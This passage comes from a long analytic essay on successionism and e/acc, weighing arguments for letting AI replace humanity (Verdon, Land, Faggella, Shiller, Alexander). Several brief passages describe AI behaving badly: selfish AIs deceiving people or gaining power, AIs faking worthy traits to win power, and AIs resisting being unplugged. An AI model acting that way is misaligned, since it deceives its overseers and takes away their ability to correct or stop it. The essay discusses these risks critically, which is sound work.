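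Neither comparison shows that people should accept replacement. Astronomers refuted a belief about the Earth's position, but wanting humans to survive is not a belief about our position, so no discovery of that kind could refute it. A new branch in evolution also doesn't require the old one to disappear. Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor, and both are alive today.

Other passages are more comforting. Verdon and bayeslord want to preserve "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence", and warn that holding civilisation still would mean giving up huge benefits. They also tell readers not to worry about unconscious AI, because conscious forms of intelligence would outcompete it. Studio Dirt describes another e/acc text as calling for the survival of "not just human consciousness" but whatever other consciousness emerges, which suggests that human consciousness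 will survive too.

Readers who assume that "life" includes their families could take this as a promise that their families will have a better future, while others could take it as a plan to leave biological humans behind. The text supports both readings because it says much more about whether intelligence will last than about what will happen to people. It contains no argument that a superintelligence would treat humans well.

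Many supporters never had to choose between the two readings. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that e/acc became popular with technologists with no connection to AI because it responded to wider public suspicion of their industry.

Verdon was already calling himself a post-humanist in July 2022, so a later statement that machines may succeed humans is not in itself evidence that he retreated to that view. The comforting passages don't say that intelligence will make AI kind to humans, so they can't serve as the earlier claim of benevolence that a fallback requires.

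### The debt to Nick Land

In a footnote, Verdon and bayeslord credit the English philosopher Nick Land with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence. They also call the end point of acceleration the "technocapital singularity", a phrase from Land's essay "Meltdown". Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and co-founded a group there that mixed philosophy, fiction and the occult. He is often called the father of accelerationism, though the critic Benjamin Noys gave the idea its name in 2010.

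According to Palladium, Land thinks that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, and that it runs on human brains only until something better is available. He believes that in modern societies the means replace the ends. For example, people set up companies to make things they want, but competition forces the companies to put growth first. Humans then become a kind of equipment that loses value as better equipment appears. Like Verdon and bayeslord, he thinks the pressure towards intelligence has its basis in thermodynamics.

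Land draws the opposite conclusion for humans. In "Meltdown", from the mid-1990s, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". *The no-human future* (2026), an essay in Aeon, traces his philosophy to a wish to attack human self-importance. In the late 1980s he hoped that a revolt against capitalism would undermine it. By 1993 he had begun to think that capitalism's own technology would do so more effectively.

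The essay contrasts Land with Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that the "techno-capital machine" may be the most pro-human thing there is, because it works for us. Andreessen and Land describe similar machinery but disagree about whom it serves. Andreessen can point to two centuries in which markets and technology made most people much richer. Land can answer that the machinery then depended on people as workers and customers, and that advanced AI may end this dependence. Past prosperity is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a superintelligence arrived.

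Verdon and bayeslord come between the two. They keep Land's idea of capitalism as an intelligence that should grow without human direction, and they share his lack of attachment to the human form, but they write hopefully about civilisation and never say that humans must die out. Breland, in *Merchants of Death*, notes that e/acc's current supporters distance themselves from Land. Xenogothic, who writes about the older accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as a new brand of market optimism in the blog post *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). That description fits Andreessen's version better than the founding text, which treats the human form as optional.

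Land also thinks nobody can stop the process. Palladium replies that people who can't change such a plan may as well live a good life.

### What delay would cost on a cosmic scale

Verdon and bayeslord want civilisation to expand beyond the solar system, because most free energy lies there. Their call for speed is therefore open to an objection Hendrycks raised against Page, Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that going slower would lose at most a few galaxies a year. They would be lost because stars burn out and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach.

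Suppose ten billion galaxies are within reach and each year of delay loses three. A ten-year pause would lose 30 galaxies, or three billionths of the total. The pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than three in a billion. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold would still be tiny if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Someone who values the future by how much of the universe intelligence will fill should therefore care far more about safety than about speed.

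An e/acc supporter can object that intelligence could still spread through the galaxies if humans went extinct. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AIs that killed humanity could build a civilisation and settle the universe. This would still be a disaster for eight billion people, and the essay calls it a "catastrophe of replacement".

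This objection is strong against anyone who counts only galaxies, but haste is still risky by that standard. People might use an early AI to start a war that destroyed civilisation before machines could maintain themselves. A government might use one to impose the permanent central control that Verdon and bayeslord fear. An AI might kill everyone and never leave the Earth. If a pause made any of these outcomes even slightly less likely, the benefit could easily outweigh the loss of 30 galaxies.

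Supporters could reply that a pause would require central control, and that this control might become permanent. That is their best answer to Hendrycks, because permanent stagnation would also lose nearly everything. But by giving it, they would concede that the few galaxies lost each year don't matter. The remaining disagreement is about whether a pause or a race is more likely to end in disaster, which can't be settled with thermodynamics.

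The essay's own case for speed is that AI might save people alive today from disease and ageing. It accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut the risk by only one point. The arithmetic supports both judgements if, without the delay, AI would prevent almost every death. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during a ten-year delay (the essay says nearly a billion). Cutting the risk by one point would save, on average, 80 million of today's eight billion people.

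This argument works only if human lives matter a great deal. Someone who uses it to oppose delay can't also treat the end of humanity as a minor downside of spreading intelligence.

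## Accepting replacement only by a worthy successor

Verdon and bayeslord ask little of humanity's replacement except that it keep growing in intelligence. Daniel Faggella asks for more. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a worthy successor to humanity.

Anyone who would accept replacement only by a worthy successor has to decide what would make an AI valuable enough and whether companies are likely to build one. This view is therefore a poor fallback for someone who wants to keep building AI fast. If AI might be unkind, it might also be unworthy, and they would have to explain why it won't be.

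### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

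In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He said the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humans may not be its best carriers. If AI could spread it much further and have bliss and forms of moral value that we could never imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let AI carry it? He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with an ethics tied forever to "23 chromosomes". The audience applauded loudly.

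The talk implies that a worthy successor must at least be conscious and be able to spread and enrich conscious life more than humans can. Neither criterion concerns how the successor treats us, so an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with blissful minds might meet both. The torch metaphor also supports less than Faggella wants, because lighting one torch from another leaves both burning. If consciousness is so precious, it's hard to see why we should let either go out.

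Afterwards, over drinks on a hotel balcony, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that companies have trained AI on human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is a very low standard for a successor, because any AI trained on human text would meet it, even one that felt nothing or turned the planet into paperclips. The remark was brief, though, and he may have had more demanding reasons.

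Faggella separates the future people want from how they want to reach it. London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him after a 2024 conference in Panama City, describes his three-by-three matrix, with goals along one side and methods along the other. The hosts liked it because it offers more choices than "accelerationists" versus "doomers". For example, someone could want AI to succeed humanity and also want strict limits on who may build it and how. This person would agree with e/acc about the goal but oppose most of what its supporters want governments to do now.

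### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for the conditional view in much more detail. His argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and ageing.
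3. We should make future generations much better off whenever that costs us comparatively little, even if different individuals come to exist as a result.
4. The land, energy and materials that humans need could support artificial creatures with much better lives.

Shiller concludes that once we can build such creatures, we should arrange for our own extinction and devote our resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller thinks replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong. He also wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children, so humanity would die out only if everyone freely chose not to have them.

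Most of the argument's moral content is in the third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He begins his defense of it with the non-identity problem, a puzzle about duties to future people. Suppose a government uses up a country's resources for a small gain today. Over a century, this policy will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from it would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, yet most of us still think it was wrong.

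Shiller infers that we can have a duty to bring about a better future even when nobody in it could complain about a worse one. He argues that it is then hard to accept a duty not to harm future generations while rejecting a duty to benefit them. When our choice determines who will exist, we can only choose between one group with good lives and another with better ones, not raise or lower the well-being of particular people. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm mattered, we would have to reject nearly all of them.

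That shows benefits to future people must have some weight, but not that they have enough to justify ending the species. A government may decide that a vaccine's future benefits outweigh its side effects without committing its citizens to giving up children so that happier beings can take their place.

People alive now may also lose more than Shiller thinks. Many people want grandchildren, and many work on things they expect later humans to continue, such as a language, a science or a religious community. John Danaher gives Shiller some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that go on after we die. If he is right, the last humans might not despair. But people could get the same benefit by creating artificial offspring while still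 having children.

Shiller considers three objections:

- **Imperfection makes life valuable.** He agrees that a life without obstacles might be empty, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. If some weaknesses are good for us, designers could choose the best ones for artificial creatures.
- **We could improve humans instead.** He replies that it will probably be easier to build new minds than to repair bodies that evolution didn't make easy to fix. Human bodies also need a great deal of food and space.
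- **Humans add to the diversity of the world.** He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

His reply about improving humans is the weakest, because it assumes that AI will advance much faster than medicine, and AIs as capable as the ones he imagines might be very good at medicine. In his reply about diversity, he concedes that replacement need not mean extinction, although humans would still have been displaced if only a token population remained.

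### How adding up welfare favours replacement

The argument appeals to anyone who judges outcomes by adding up welfare. In an invented example, ten people live on an island that produces 100 units of food and energy per generation. A human life uses 10 units and contains 60 points of welfare, while an artificial life uses 5 units and contains 90 points. The next generation can therefore consist of ten humans with 600 points of welfare in total, or twenty artificial beings with 1,800.

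If the islanders agree to have only artificial children, each loses 5 points, because some of them wanted human ones. If someone forces the change on them, each loses 30.

| Next generation | Welfare of the ten islanders | Welfare of the next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten human children | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Twenty artificial beings, by agreement | 550 | 1,800 | 2,350 |
| Twenty artificial beings, by force | 300 | 1,800 | 2,100 |

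By total welfare, peaceful replacement is almost twice as good as having human children, but forced replacement is also better, by 900 points. Shiller doesn't accept force, so he needs something other than total welfare to exclude it, such as his condition about cost or the rights discussed in connection with Larry Page.

Some philosophers count only the welfare of people who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, the islanders should have human children, because they then get 600 points instead of 550. A milder view gives future lives some weight, but less than present ones. Artificial beings add 1,200 points to the next generation and take 50 from the islanders, so peaceful replacement is better if future lives get more than about 4% of the weight of present ones. Forced replacement takes 300 points from the islanders, so it is better only if future lives get more than 25%. A moderate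 preference for existing people may therefore rule out forced replacement but still allow peaceful replacement.

Ignoring future lives altogether blocks both, but it would also permit the islanders to use up nearly everything for a tiny gain and leave their descendants barely able to live, as long as the choice changed which descendants were born. Shiller relies on our unwillingness to accept this.

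A better way to resist Shiller's argument is to return to the view that we can't wrong someone by failing to create them. A couple must try to give their child a decent life, but they don't wrong a happier child they could have had instead. Similarly, we may owe future humans a habitable planet without owing anything to artificial beings that nobody has built. Shiller would disagree, since he draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Many people find that principle too demanding even for parents.

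Simply adding up happiness or interests becomes harder to accept as the totals grow. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses the "utility monster", an imaginary being capable of vastly more happiness than an ordinary human. Someone who wants only to maximise happiness might have to give it almost everything. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* points out that if sentience gives a being moral standing, the combined interests of insects might also outweigh ours, because scientists increasingly think insects might be sentient. Someone who would give the planet to AI because its total is larger should therefore be ready to consider giving it to insects. If that seems absurd, adding up interests may be the wrong way to decide.

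Even someone who accepts every step of Shiller's moral argument can't use it to defend a race to build AI. Shiller begins by suggesting that there is something selfish in the fear of machines we can't control. But his first two premises assume that designers have solved the alignment problem and can give artificial minds whatever character they choose, making them caring, wise and emotionally stable. If designers haven't solved it, his argument doesn't apply to the AI they build.

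### Two stories about what comes after us

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he used to think Page and e/acc had an unbridgeable difference in values with Musk. He then noticed that he could take either side, depending on how he imagined the AI.

In his optimistic story, future AIs are much like the friendly robots in films. Their hopes and dreams differ from ours but are still recognisable as such. They live peacefully with humans for a while, and some humans merge with them. Eventually the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The successors remember us fondly, quarrel about politics, put up monuments to great robots of the past and make art that we couldn't understand, just as a caveman couldn't understand James Joyce.

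In his pessimistic story, an AI that wants only paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, has no art or philosophy, and does science only to make paperclips more efficiently. It destroys all records of human history because it can use the atoms in them.

Humans may disappear in both stories, so someone who cares only about the survival of the species might consider both of them disasters. Alexander thinks the optimistic story could be basically fine. He expects the default outcome to fall between the two, and uses several criteria to judge how good it would be.

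The most important trait in a successor is consciousness. Alexander thinks its disappearance from the universe might be a total loss, since nothing would matter to anyone. He would also accept AI more readily as a successor if it consisted of many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model such as GPT can run at once, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. In the island example, if the twenty artificial beings were copies of one program thinking the same thoughts, it isn't obvious that they would count as twenty lives rather than one.

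Alexander also hopes that a successor would be curious and care about art, science and philosophy. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to study physics, but perhaps not to make art. If humans make art largely to impress one another, an AI that doesn't think of itself as one individual among many may not make any. Music may be a by-product of the way our brains work. Engineers who trained an AI ruthlessly towards one goal might unintentionally remove all such interests.

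Shiller could answer that designers can build in a love of music. Perhaps they can, but a company that sells accounting software has little reason to, particularly if it makes the product slower.

A more basic objection is that Alexander's criteria reflect what humans happen to enjoy. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, in which a great future has recognisably human values, with views like Faggella's, in which a great future must be radically different from the present. A superintelligence might well discover goods that we can't conceive of. But nobody can check an AI for such goods, and the makers of any AI could claim that it has them. People deciding whether to hand over the future can use only criteria they understand, even if these leave something out.

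### Whether unconscious AI would lose

Verdon and bayeslord say we needn't worry about unconscious successors, because conscious intelligences would outcompete them. If they are right, competition will satisfy Alexander's most important criterion, consciousness, without anyone having to aim for it.

Their best evidence is that evolution produced conscious animals. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) tries to explain consciousness by starting from organisms with bodies shaped by natural selection. If consciousness helped those organisms survive, it might help AI as well.

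But engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to work with living cells. Feathers help birds fly, but aeroplanes don't need them. Consciousness might likewise be how animals came to learn and plan, while a machine does both by other means. Chess grandmasters already lose to programs that few people think are conscious. Chess is only a game with fixed rules, but these losses show that consciousness isn't always an advantage.

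Competition can also favour consciousness only if being conscious changes what an AI does or what it costs. If two programs keep a firm's accounts equally fast and well, and only one of them feels anything, the firm has no reason to prefer the one that does. If producing those feelings takes extra electricity, the firm would do better to buy the other program, which is cheaper to run.

Alexander leaves open whether an AI that replaced us would be conscious. If we are lucky, he says, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have at least as much of it as we do. If we are unlucky, consciousness comes with only a few of the many useful ways to process information. He refers to Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, in which highly intelligent aliens have no inner life.

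Hendrycks is much more pessimistic about competition. Natural selection occurs whenever varied individuals pass on their traits with unequal success. AIs differ from one another, and developers copy the ones that do well, so he expects AI to evolve. He argues that this process will tend to favour selfish AIs, which spread their own traits at the expense of others, for example by deceiving people or gaining power over them. Even a virus is selfish in this sense, so the word doesn't imply any feeling of greed.

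This shows that winning a competition would be no evidence that an AI was worthy. It doesn't refute Verdon and bayeslord, because a selfish AI might be conscious. But e/acc's supporters can't easily trust competition to produce conscious AI and then deny that it could produce ruthless AI.

They could reply that cooperation also evolves, and that cooperative AIs might build a splendid civilisation, even if it left humans out. Whether cooperative or ruthless AIs win may depend a great deal on the starting conditions, which are easier to get right if nobody is rushing.

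### How likely conscious AI is

Recent work on AI consciousness gives advocates of a worthy successor little to rely on. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He therefore thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible if AI becomes more like brains or living things. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that an essay by Seth on the same theme won the 2025 Berggruen prize.

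If Seth is right, a language model could surpass humans at every intellectual task and still be no more worthy than Alexander's paperclip maximiser. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) similarly considers whether an AI that did everything better than humans would be entitled to lead the universe, and finds that humans have a biological advantage others have overlooked.

Some sceptics, including Seth, point out that AI systems lack autopoiesis, the ability of a living thing to construct and maintain itself, as a cell does by constantly replacing parts of its membrane. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel says he doesn't see why consciousness should require this. He also describes a simple AI system that would have it, and argues that engineers could design standard AI systems the same way. If he is right, the lack of autopoiesis doesn't permanently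 rule out conscious AI. But an AI that rebuilt and maintained itself would probably be harder to switch off, so making AI more lifelike in the hope of making it conscious might also make it more dangerous.

In a footnote, Shiller argues briefly that machines could be conscious. If engineers built artificial neurons that did what real neurons do and joined them into the right structures, the result would act as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that it had experiences too. This argument is plausible for a close copy of a brain, but much weaker for a language model, which is not such a copy and describes feelings as people do because it has learned from their writing. Shiller accepts that it would be very reasonable to think we can never know whether we have created an artificial mind.

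Consciousness alone wouldn't make an AI a worthy successor. A conscious AI might be miserable, or it might find none of its experiences pleasant or unpleasant, in which case many philosophers would say it had no welfare. Faggella's bliss and Shiller's better lives both require an AI whose experiences are mostly good, which is harder to establish than whether it is conscious.

This uncertainty weakens the case for speed. In the earlier calculation about delay, haste was worthwhile only if a future with an unkind successor was worth more than about 0.93 of one with a kind AI. Even if we assume, very generously, that an unkind successor would be worth as much as a kind AI if it were conscious, and nothing if it weren't, an advocate of haste would have to be more than about 93% sure that it would be conscious. It's hard to see how anyone could be that sure while experts still disagree about whether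 computation can produce consciousness at all.

### Accepting a successor in principle and opposing haste

Some of the people most worried about AI don't object to succession itself. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery writes that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse the replacement of humanity by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI, and would even prefer it to a future in which our actual descendants spread through space more slowly and achieve less total value. She disagrees with this view, and her claim about how many people hold it is an impression, not a survey result. But several people who write about AI safety have defended similar views.

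Alexander says that maybe the future should be human and maybe it shouldn't, but that the kind of AI he would be comfortable handing it to won't appear by default. He adds that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust with the final fate of humanity. In both cases, researchers have to find out what an AI values and how to influence it. People who want AI to take over and people who want it to remain a tool therefore have reason to support much of the same research, at least for now.

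In June 2026 the research group Forethought published an argument for letting morally reflective AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Forethought considers the worry that such AIs might pursue a good so alien that humans would hate the result. One reply is that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway. Another is that humans and AIs could make a deal in which current human values govern the region around us and AIs create as much value as possible in distant parts of space. Bostrom similarly proposed keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Under such a deal, humans would lose their leading place in the universe but would not have to die out.

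Joe Carlsmith gives "successor" a different meaning. In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he says the successor should be a whole civilisation that has become wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly and find out what is really good. Brad Carson could probably have agreed with much of this at the symposium. Carlsmith's view shows how seriously one can take Faggella's question without accepting replacement.

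People who are open to succession have good reasons to wait. One is that we may be wrong about what makes a being valuable. Suppose a researcher believes that intelligence alone determines a being's worth, and releases a superintelligence to inherit the Earth. If he later decides that happiness matters more, he can't take the Earth back. A slow and cautious transition would give people time to find such mistakes, and they could support it without preferring humans merely because they are human.

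Another reason is that a worthy successor may be hard to tell from a good imitation. An AI that had read Alexander's essay would know to talk about its hopes, individuality and love of music. If it wanted power, it would have a motive to claim these qualities whether or not it had them. Testers would need a way to examine the AI that didn't depend on its own account of itself, and developing one takes time.

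A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* objects to ruling out every possible form of successionism now, but agrees that many forms are obviously bad and that we should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. Someone with this view can oppose building a successor this decade without supporting a permanent ban, and leave the decision about later centuries to people who know more.

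An impatient successionist could object that humans will never think any AI good enough and will keep raising the standard for as long as they have power. Forethought similarly argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal in any case, so a handover needs only to be better than the alternative. Demanding a perfect successor would be unreasonable. But besides permanent human rule, the alternatives to handing over to the first superintelligence may include a later handover to an AI that people have tested for longer and understand better.

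## What advocates said when the benevolence claim was challenged

To show that an advocate shifted from reassurance to successionism, we need evidence that they first said AI would be good for humans, then faced doubts about that claim, and then called human displacement acceptable.

This rule is looser than the definition of a fallback. It covers any claim that AI will be good for people, whether the speaker expects this to come from intelligence, markets or something else, because few speakers say which. It also doesn't require that the speaker still wanted to build AI fast. Every fallback therefore counts as a shift under this rule, but some shifts may not be fallbacks.

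A case that isn't a shift can take several forms:

- The speaker held both views at once.
- The speaker held successionism first, and offered reassurance later or never.
- The speaker kept to the claim that AI will be good for humans.
- The speaker moved towards reassurance, playing down an earlier acceptance of displacement.
- The record is unclear.

### Yudkowsky's test for Verdon

In December 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon could usefully debate, because they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. As he saw it, they expected the same future, which Verdon called good and Yudkowsky called terrible.

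Yudkowsky then wrote out what Verdon would have to say if he favoured speed because he expected AI to be benevolent. The imagined speaker commits himself to four things:

1. AIs built on almost any design principles will care about other minds for their own sake, and will look on the universe with conscious wonder.
2. They will raise to their own level every human who asks for it and nobody who doesn't, and will forbid slavery, and anything worse, wherever they govern.
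3. This is a fact about the physical world that anyone could come to know, and not a creed.
4. It is a crux of his position, meaning that he would "back off" if someone convinced him it was false.

The promise to back off is the most useful part, because anyone can attach a happy forecast to a plan they would carry out anyway. If a builder says his dam is safe but keeps filling the reservoir after engineers show him cracks, safety was never his reason for building it. A speaker who has told everyone in advance what would change his mind also can't easily claim later that it never mattered.

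The rest of the statement is stricter than it needs to be. Dalrymple relies on benevolence without claiming that almost any design would produce it. Someone could also expect AI to treat people well without expecting it to make them superintelligent on request. So refusing to endorse the whole statement would not by itself make Verdon a successionist.

At least one reader replied that, with some caveats, it was pretty much what they believed, and that their crux was doubt about the orthogonality thesis. Verdon appears never to have answered it directly. He had turned down a debate with Dwarkesh Patel and had earlier pulled out of one with Hendrycks. These refusals are weak evidence about his beliefs, since people avoid debates for many reasons.

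One defender thought it dishonest to infer, from Verdon's lack of attachment to biology, that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. According to this defender, Verdon expects conscious life to survive, because by his own standard a world with less consciousness would be worth less. He also trusts markets to make AI safe, since exterminating humanity would be an enormous economic loss. The defender said Verdon would be glad to see AI survive without humans only if they had already died out for some other reason, such as an asteroid or a failure to have enough children.

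The asteroid example makes Verdon's view sound mild, and even Panickssery could sympathise with it. But the appeal to consciousness protects humans much less than the defender suggests, because an AI that killed everyone could replace the lost consciousness by running more conscious minds. By that standard, Verdon would have reason to mourn lost consciousness, but not humans in particular.

Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether their dispute was over values or facts. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI in November 2023, as saying that effective altruists and e/accs are mostly the same people and differ only in "a value judgment on whether or not humanity getting wiped out is a problem". Verdon's defender thought the two groups differed mainly over whether markets make AI safe, which is a question of fact.

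The missing answer matters because it bears on whether Verdon would change his mind about speed if shown proof that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He would not if Shear is right about him, but would if the defender is right. But Shear was also describing a whole movement, and many people who used the label had never thought about human extinction, let alone accepted it.

### The debate with Connor Leahy

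Verdon did agree to debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and wants strict limits on advanced AI development. The fullest commentary is *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly opposes e/acc. Mowshowitz had trouble telling which version of Verdon he was listening to.

Verdon sometimes discussed trade-offs, asked good questions and accepted much of what his critics believe, and sometimes made sweeping claims as if they were moderate. According to Mowshowitz, he switched back and forth between reasonable statements and much stronger claims, often several times. In several cases he insisted that he was asking for very little, a few minutes after asking for far more. He did not show the combative manner he uses on social media, but he resumed it online soon afterwards.

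This is closer to Kulveit's motte and bailey than to a fallback. Verdon went back and forth between positions within a single conversation, so the debate can't be used to date a switch from one to another.

Mowshowitz also records that Verdon at one point clearly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. This concession matters because if growth were all that mattered, human survival could matter only as a means to it, and humans would be dispensable once machines grew faster. If Verdon has other ultimate values, human survival might be one of them. However, he made the admission only briefly, without saying what those other values were.

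Mowshowitz thought that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works. That gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that the quarrel was about values. But Mowshowitz added that the remaining differences were important enough to change key decisions, so he did not think the worth of humanity was their only disagreement.

In 2026 Verdon explained to Manifold why he sounds so different in different places. He said he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". Social media rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, he said, so opinion tended to settle at two extremes. Almost everyone in AI around San Francisco seemed to him to be at the cautious extreme, so he deliberately took the opposite one. He added that he could reach far more people by posting a hundred short, blunt messages a day than by making one careful argument.

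If that is true, his posts are poor evidence of what he believes. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one of the best known, in which he says e/acc is "building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Taken literally, this means that humans serve a process that matters more than they do. But if he designed it as a slogan, it is mostly evidence of what he thought would spread. The explanation is also convenient, since a speaker can use it to disown anything embarrassing. His long interviews are better evidence of his beliefs.

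### Verdon's interview with Steve Hsu

Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, interviewed Verdon for Manifold in mid-2026. Hsu is sympathetic to e/acc and says something will have gone very badly wrong if some "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future. But he put the case for humanity to Verdon more than once, in a form that listing benefits could not answer.

He began gently by asking what Verdon says to someone at a party who is worried that AI will kill everyone. Verdon joked that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He then appealed to "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a belief that makes itself come true. He argued that people steer the world towards the future they imagine, so those who dwell on disaster make it more likely. His example was a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, creates one and lets it escape.

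This is partly true, because research into a danger can create it, but worrying about a danger does not generally cause it. Engineers, for example, build safer bridges by studying how bridges collapse. The reply also gives no reason to expect AI to be kind, and it shifts the blame for an unkind AI onto the people who warned about it.

Hsu then spoke for people who feel that nothing could compensate them for humanity's disappearance, however much better its successors were. Verdon answered that he understood the feeling, because natural selection favours creatures that want their genes to continue. But he asked listeners to look from the outside and see every tribe and culture as competing for territory in a big Petri dish. He said they all consist of the same rare and precious kind of matter, and that the world needs a morality that doesn't depend on substrate.

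Verdon explained why people want humanity to survive but gave them no reason to stop wanting it. A biologist can explain a mother's love for her child in the same way without making her love the child any less. Verdon argued that human safety should not be the only concern, rather than saying that humans would be safe.

When Hsu said that such people would veto any future without the human "ape", Verdon repeated his slogan about accelerating or dying. He also pointed out that humans would keep changing through genetic drift even if everyone shut down every machine, and asked what preserving the present species could mean. That is a fair question for anyone who wants humans to stay exactly as they are, but it doesn't answer Panickssery, who accepts gradual change through descendants and objects only to replacement by something else.

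Verdon thinks that humans who stay biological and unchanging will slowly become less fit and die out. Humans might avoid this by altering their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or by merging with machines. He also predicts purely artificial minds with no ties to humans. He expects all of these outcomes and says he is "at peace with all these paths".

This is the clearest acceptance of displacement in the interview, but it falls short of approval. Verdon is at peace partly because he thinks nobody can stop the process, and some of the paths lead to altered humans rather than to humans disappearing. He also doesn't seem wholly convinced that the process is unstoppable, because he fears that regulators could halt progress. He describes at length how frightened regulators might create a world government, ban private computing and leave civilisation to stagnate until an asteroid destroyed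 it, and says he would rather die than see that outcome.

Hsu later imagined aliens visiting the solar system and judging our civilisation by how much of the Sun's energy it captured. He said the goal of capturing energy is very different from the happiness of apes and might require brains very different from ours. When he asked if this was a fair account of what e/accs want, Verdon replied, "Yeah, totally." Verdon added that people need not leave their own brains behind, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and nobody has explored how intelligent biological minds could become.

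He gave the successionist answer and the reassuring one within a few seconds of each other. Much of the interview is reassuring. He hopes AI will lengthen lives, improve health and help to redesign the human genome. He says people who settle Mars could adapt by having vast numbers of children, most of whom would suffer and die, or by engineering the necessary changes. He prefers engineering, which suggests he cares about how human descendants fare.

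He even appeals to a concern for suffering that is hard to reconcile with his philosophy. He says that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and prefers to measure progress by how much free energy is captured. Yet he also warns against causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and calls decentralising AI moral because it would prevent wars and save lives. Either he has values that he didn't get from physics, as he conceded to Leahy, or he is appealing to listeners who have such values.

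Verdon says that people who fear AI imagine it as greedy and suspicious, like a human, whereas today's models have little or no interest in preserving themselves. They start up, read some notes about what came before, do a bit of work and shut down. He doesn't predict that AI will be benevolent, and he accepts that AIs could come to value their own persistence. If they did, he says, a group of humans who wanted to unplug them would cause the war that the group feared.

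That is a warning to leave AI alone, and it is compatible with AI being quite dangerous. It also creates a problem for anyone who finds a particular AI misbehaving, because they would presumably want to unplug it. A machine that is harmless as long as nobody tries to switch it off is not kind in the sense the benevolence claim requires.

We can compare the interview with Yudkowsky's statement. Verdon does not say that almost any AI will care about other minds. He wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome", which would be unnecessary if that outcome would result from intelligence alone. He hopes that AI will improve humans, but he doesn't claim that it will offer this to everyone who asks. He also names no discovery about AI's character that would make him favour a slower pace.

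Verdon seems to care more about who holds power. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between companies or countries, because the stronger could then predict and control the weaker. He therefore wants open-source AI and a constitutional right to own computing power. To learn what would change his mind, a critic might do better to ask what he would do if spreading powerful AI widely proved more dangerous than concentrating it.

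His views on government have softened. He says he once wanted no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is important, and that AI may eventually need some regulation. He still opposes all the regulation currently proposed. This change concerns who should control AI and has no obvious connection with whether humans should survive it.

### Andreessen and bayeslord in 2023

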